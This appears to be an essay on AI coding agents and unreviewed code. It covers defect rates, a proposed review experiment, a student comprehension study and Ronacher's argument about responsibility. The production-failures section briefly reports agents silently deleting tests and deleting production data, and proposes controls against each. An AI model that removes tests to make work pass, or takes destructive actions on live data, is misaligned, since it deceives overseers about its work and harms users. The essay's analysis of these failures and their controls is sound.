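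Randomised experiments would give firmer answers, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026), which measures the abilities and effects of AI systems, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. It began a larger experiment that August but judged the data unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the experiment probably underestimated how much AI now speeds people up.

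### Separating AI use from skipped review

If a team makes *N* changes with defect rate *d* and escape rate *e*, then *N·d·e* defects reach users. Adopting AI changes *N* and perhaps *d*, while dropping human review changes *e*.

Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, 5% of them defective, and its checks and reviewers miss 20% of the defects. One defect a month reaches users. With an agent, the team makes 200 changes of the same quality, and two defects reach users. The team then stops reading changes, the share of defects missed rises to 30%, and three reach users. A before-and-after comparison would show three times as many defects reaching users, but only one of the two additional defects comes from the missing review. The other comes from the doubled output.

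Counting defects per change instead of per month removes the effect of volume, but a higher rate could still mean either that the agent makes more mistakes or that the team catches fewer. The flat revert rate at the company where the share of unreviewed changes tripled can't separate these explanations either, because the agents, the reviewers and the types of work all changed over the same months.

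A company could measure the effect of review directly. It would send a random half of the changes that already qualify for automatic merging to human reviewers, then count the incidents each half causes and the repairs it needs over the next few months. This experiment would avoid METR's difficulty because nobody would have to give up AI.

An experiment comparing incidents from read and unread changes would need a large sample. Suppose 1% of unread changes cause an incident and reading prevents half of those incidents. The experiment would then need about 4,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At about 3,000 changes a week, Meta's RACER would produce enough in a little over three weeks. If incidents were ten times rarer, the experiment would need about ten times as many changes.

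This design would miss harm that builds up slowly. If unread changes gradually make a program harder to understand, that also affects the changes someone did read in the same program, so the two groups look alike. To measure this harm, a company would have to assign whole projects to different review policies and follow them for a year or more, and few companies have enough comparable projects to do that.

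### Failures in production

Production incidents can show what kinds of harm unread changes do, though not how often. In his foreword to DORA's 2025 report, quoted by QA Financial, the software author Gene Kim says he has seen or experienced AI use leading to silently deleted tests, "obviously broken functionality" and deleted production data. His recollections are brief, so it isn't clear whether anyone had read the changes beforehand, but we can still say which control would probably have worked in each case.

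| Failure | Control |
|---|---|
| An agent silently deletes tests | Compare the list of tests before and after the change, and require a person's approval for any removal |
| A main function of the product is obviously broken | Run the most common user tasks from beginning to end before release |
| An agent deletes production data | Give the agent no permission to delete live data, and regularly restore a backup to confirm that it works |

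Careful reading could have caught the first two. It is less dependable for the third, because an agent may delete data by running a command that never appears in a pull request. Reviewing all the code would not have prevented that, but removing the agent's permission to delete data would have.

An incident is evidence about unread output only if its report includes who or what wrote the change, whether anyone read it, which checks ran, and whether the fault was visible in the code. Knowing that AI wrote the change proves little on its own. If AI writes 80% of a company's changes and they are exactly as safe as the others, they will still cause 80% of the incidents.

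Even a complete report is read with hindsight, and once people know where a fault is, it usually looks easier to find than it was. A fairer test is to hide the fault among ordinary changes and give them all to reviewers who don't know about the incident. If most reviewers miss it, reading probably wouldn't have prevented the incident. The Bun team's public list of faults from its port would suit this test because it gives a specific cause in the code for many of them.

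### What do people understand about code they didn't write?

Defect counts don't show whether people can still explain or change their own software. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this ability in 54 computer science students. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board.

The researchers randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly, let the student inspect each edit before accepting it, and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

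Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, with only short extracts of it to look at.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent extracts is from your code? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this extract for? | 63% | 86% |
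| What would happen if this extract changed? | 74% | 75% |

*Average scores.*

Guessing would give 50% on the first type of question, so students with the agent hardly recognised their own code. That is less serious than failing to explain what an extract does, because a programmer can look up the code. The two groups did equally well on the last type, which tests whether people can predict the program's behaviour. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how a program behaves.

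Next, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their game, such as a reset button. This time everyone had only the chatbot. Students who had used the agent scored just 3.8 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −16.3 to +23.9. A statistical model splits the difference into three parts:

17.7 (better code to start from) − 20.4 (weaker comprehension) + 6.5 (everything else) = 3.8.

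The agent gave its users a better starting point, but they seem to have lost that advantage because they understood the code less well. The sizes of these two effects are less certain than their total, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not how well the students understood the code. The interval is also wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm.

#### Would reading the code have helped?

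Seven students who used the agent sometimes accepted its edits one file at a time, which suggests they were reading them. They averaged 78% on the comprehension questions. Six sometimes sent a new request without reviewing the last edit, which automatically accepted that edit, and they averaged 62%. The more careful students had also done better on an earlier programming quiz, so reading may explain only part of the gap. Their average was still below the chatbot group's, which was about 84%.

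If this pattern holds more widely, people lose some understanding when they stop writing code, and more when they stop reading it. Requiring review would then recover only part of the loss. Students also understood the agent's code better when it was shorter and had fewer comments. Both findings are exploratory and come from the 27 students who used the agent.

A working product may also be weaker evidence of its author's understanding than before. Students who had done well on the quiz built better games with the chatbot. Nearly everyone built a good game with the agent, but students with weaker quiz results understood theirs less. A manager who sees only finished features therefore can't tell which developers could repair them. Wang and colleagues cite a survey by the software company Sonar in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty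 reviewing what agents produce.

The experiment tested students on one small program with an older model, so it may exaggerate or understate the effect on professionals who work on the same software for years. The students also couldn't use the agent for the second task, although most developers normally would. A newer agent might have added the features easily, whether or not the student understood the code. Human understanding would then matter mainly when the agent fails, or when someone has to decide what to ask it for or explain the result.

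Experienced developers may keep more of this understanding. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes developers who control their agents through plans and validation. Someone who wrote the plan should know what each part of a program is for, even if they don't recognise individual lines. A comprehension test like Balepur and colleagues' could show whether this is true.

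### Can someone answer for code that nobody has read?

*The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) gives a reason, independent of defect rates, for understanding code. Ronacher, an open-source programmer, observes that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, and that AI has reversed this. Unreviewed work now piles up. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. A project in this position can accept fewer changes, or let machines review changes as well as write them.

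Ronacher doubts that machine review removes the need for people. The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody must be responsible for software that people use.
2. A machine can't be responsible.
3. People can take responsibility only for what they are able to understand.
4. So people must be able to understand what the machines produce, and their capacity to do so limits how much they can release.

The obvious objection to the third step is that people already answer for things they haven't examined, such as compiled code. A car company is responsible for its brakes, although its managers haven't inspected every part that came from a supplier. Ronacher offers a similar example from the textile industry. When factories replaced individual weavers, the factory became responsible for a bad piece of cloth and replaced it.

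These comparisons work because people have other grounds for trust, and an agent's output may lack them.

| Grounds for trust | Compiler | Brake part from a supplier | New feature from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact specification | The definition of the language | A drawing with permitted tolerances | Often a short request |
| Record on the same task | Many earlier programs | Many identical parts | None for this feature |
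| Somebody who understands how it works | The compiler's developers | The supplier's engineers | Possibly nobody |
| A way to limit the harm | Tests of the finished program | Inspection and recalls | Depends on the feature |

The third row shows the biggest difference. A programmer who doesn't understand a compiler can report a fault to someone who does. If an agent writes a feature and no one reads the code, there may be no one who understands it. Another agent can explain the code, but somebody has to judge whether the explanation is right.

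The factory comparison fits some of an agent's work better than the rest. Removing dead code is a narrow, repeated task with a record of earlier results, and a team can usually restore code that turns out to be needed. A company can reasonably take responsibility for thousands of such changes without reading each one, as a factory does for its cloth. A new way of calculating customers' refunds has no such record, and a mistake can cost people money before anyone notices. Somebody should understand the rules it follows, and preferably the code as well.

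"Responsible" can also mean two things. One is paying for the damage and fixing it, which a company can promise without anyone having read the code. The other is being able to explain what went wrong and prevent it from happening again. That requires understanding, which an engineer can sometimes gain after the failure by reading the faulty change and the agent's logs. But an engineer who doesn't know the program takes longer to repair it. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute and the repair takes 30 minutes longer, the lack of understanding costs $30,000.

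A required signature doesn't guarantee a careful review. Ronacher imagines machines writing and reviewing changes overnight for people to "rubber stamp in the morning". Someone who approves 100 changes in an hour has 36 seconds for each. The company could then blame that person for a fault they had no real chance to prevent.

Ronacher accepts that responsibility might move upwards from individuals, but doesn't see how it would happen. Imprint offers a partial answer by counting errors from its fast track as failures of the system. For this to amount to responsibility, somebody has to be in charge of the checks, know what they miss, and have the authority to stop automatic merging when the checks fail. That person has to understand the software well enough to recognise when the checks no longer fit it, but doesn't need to read every change.
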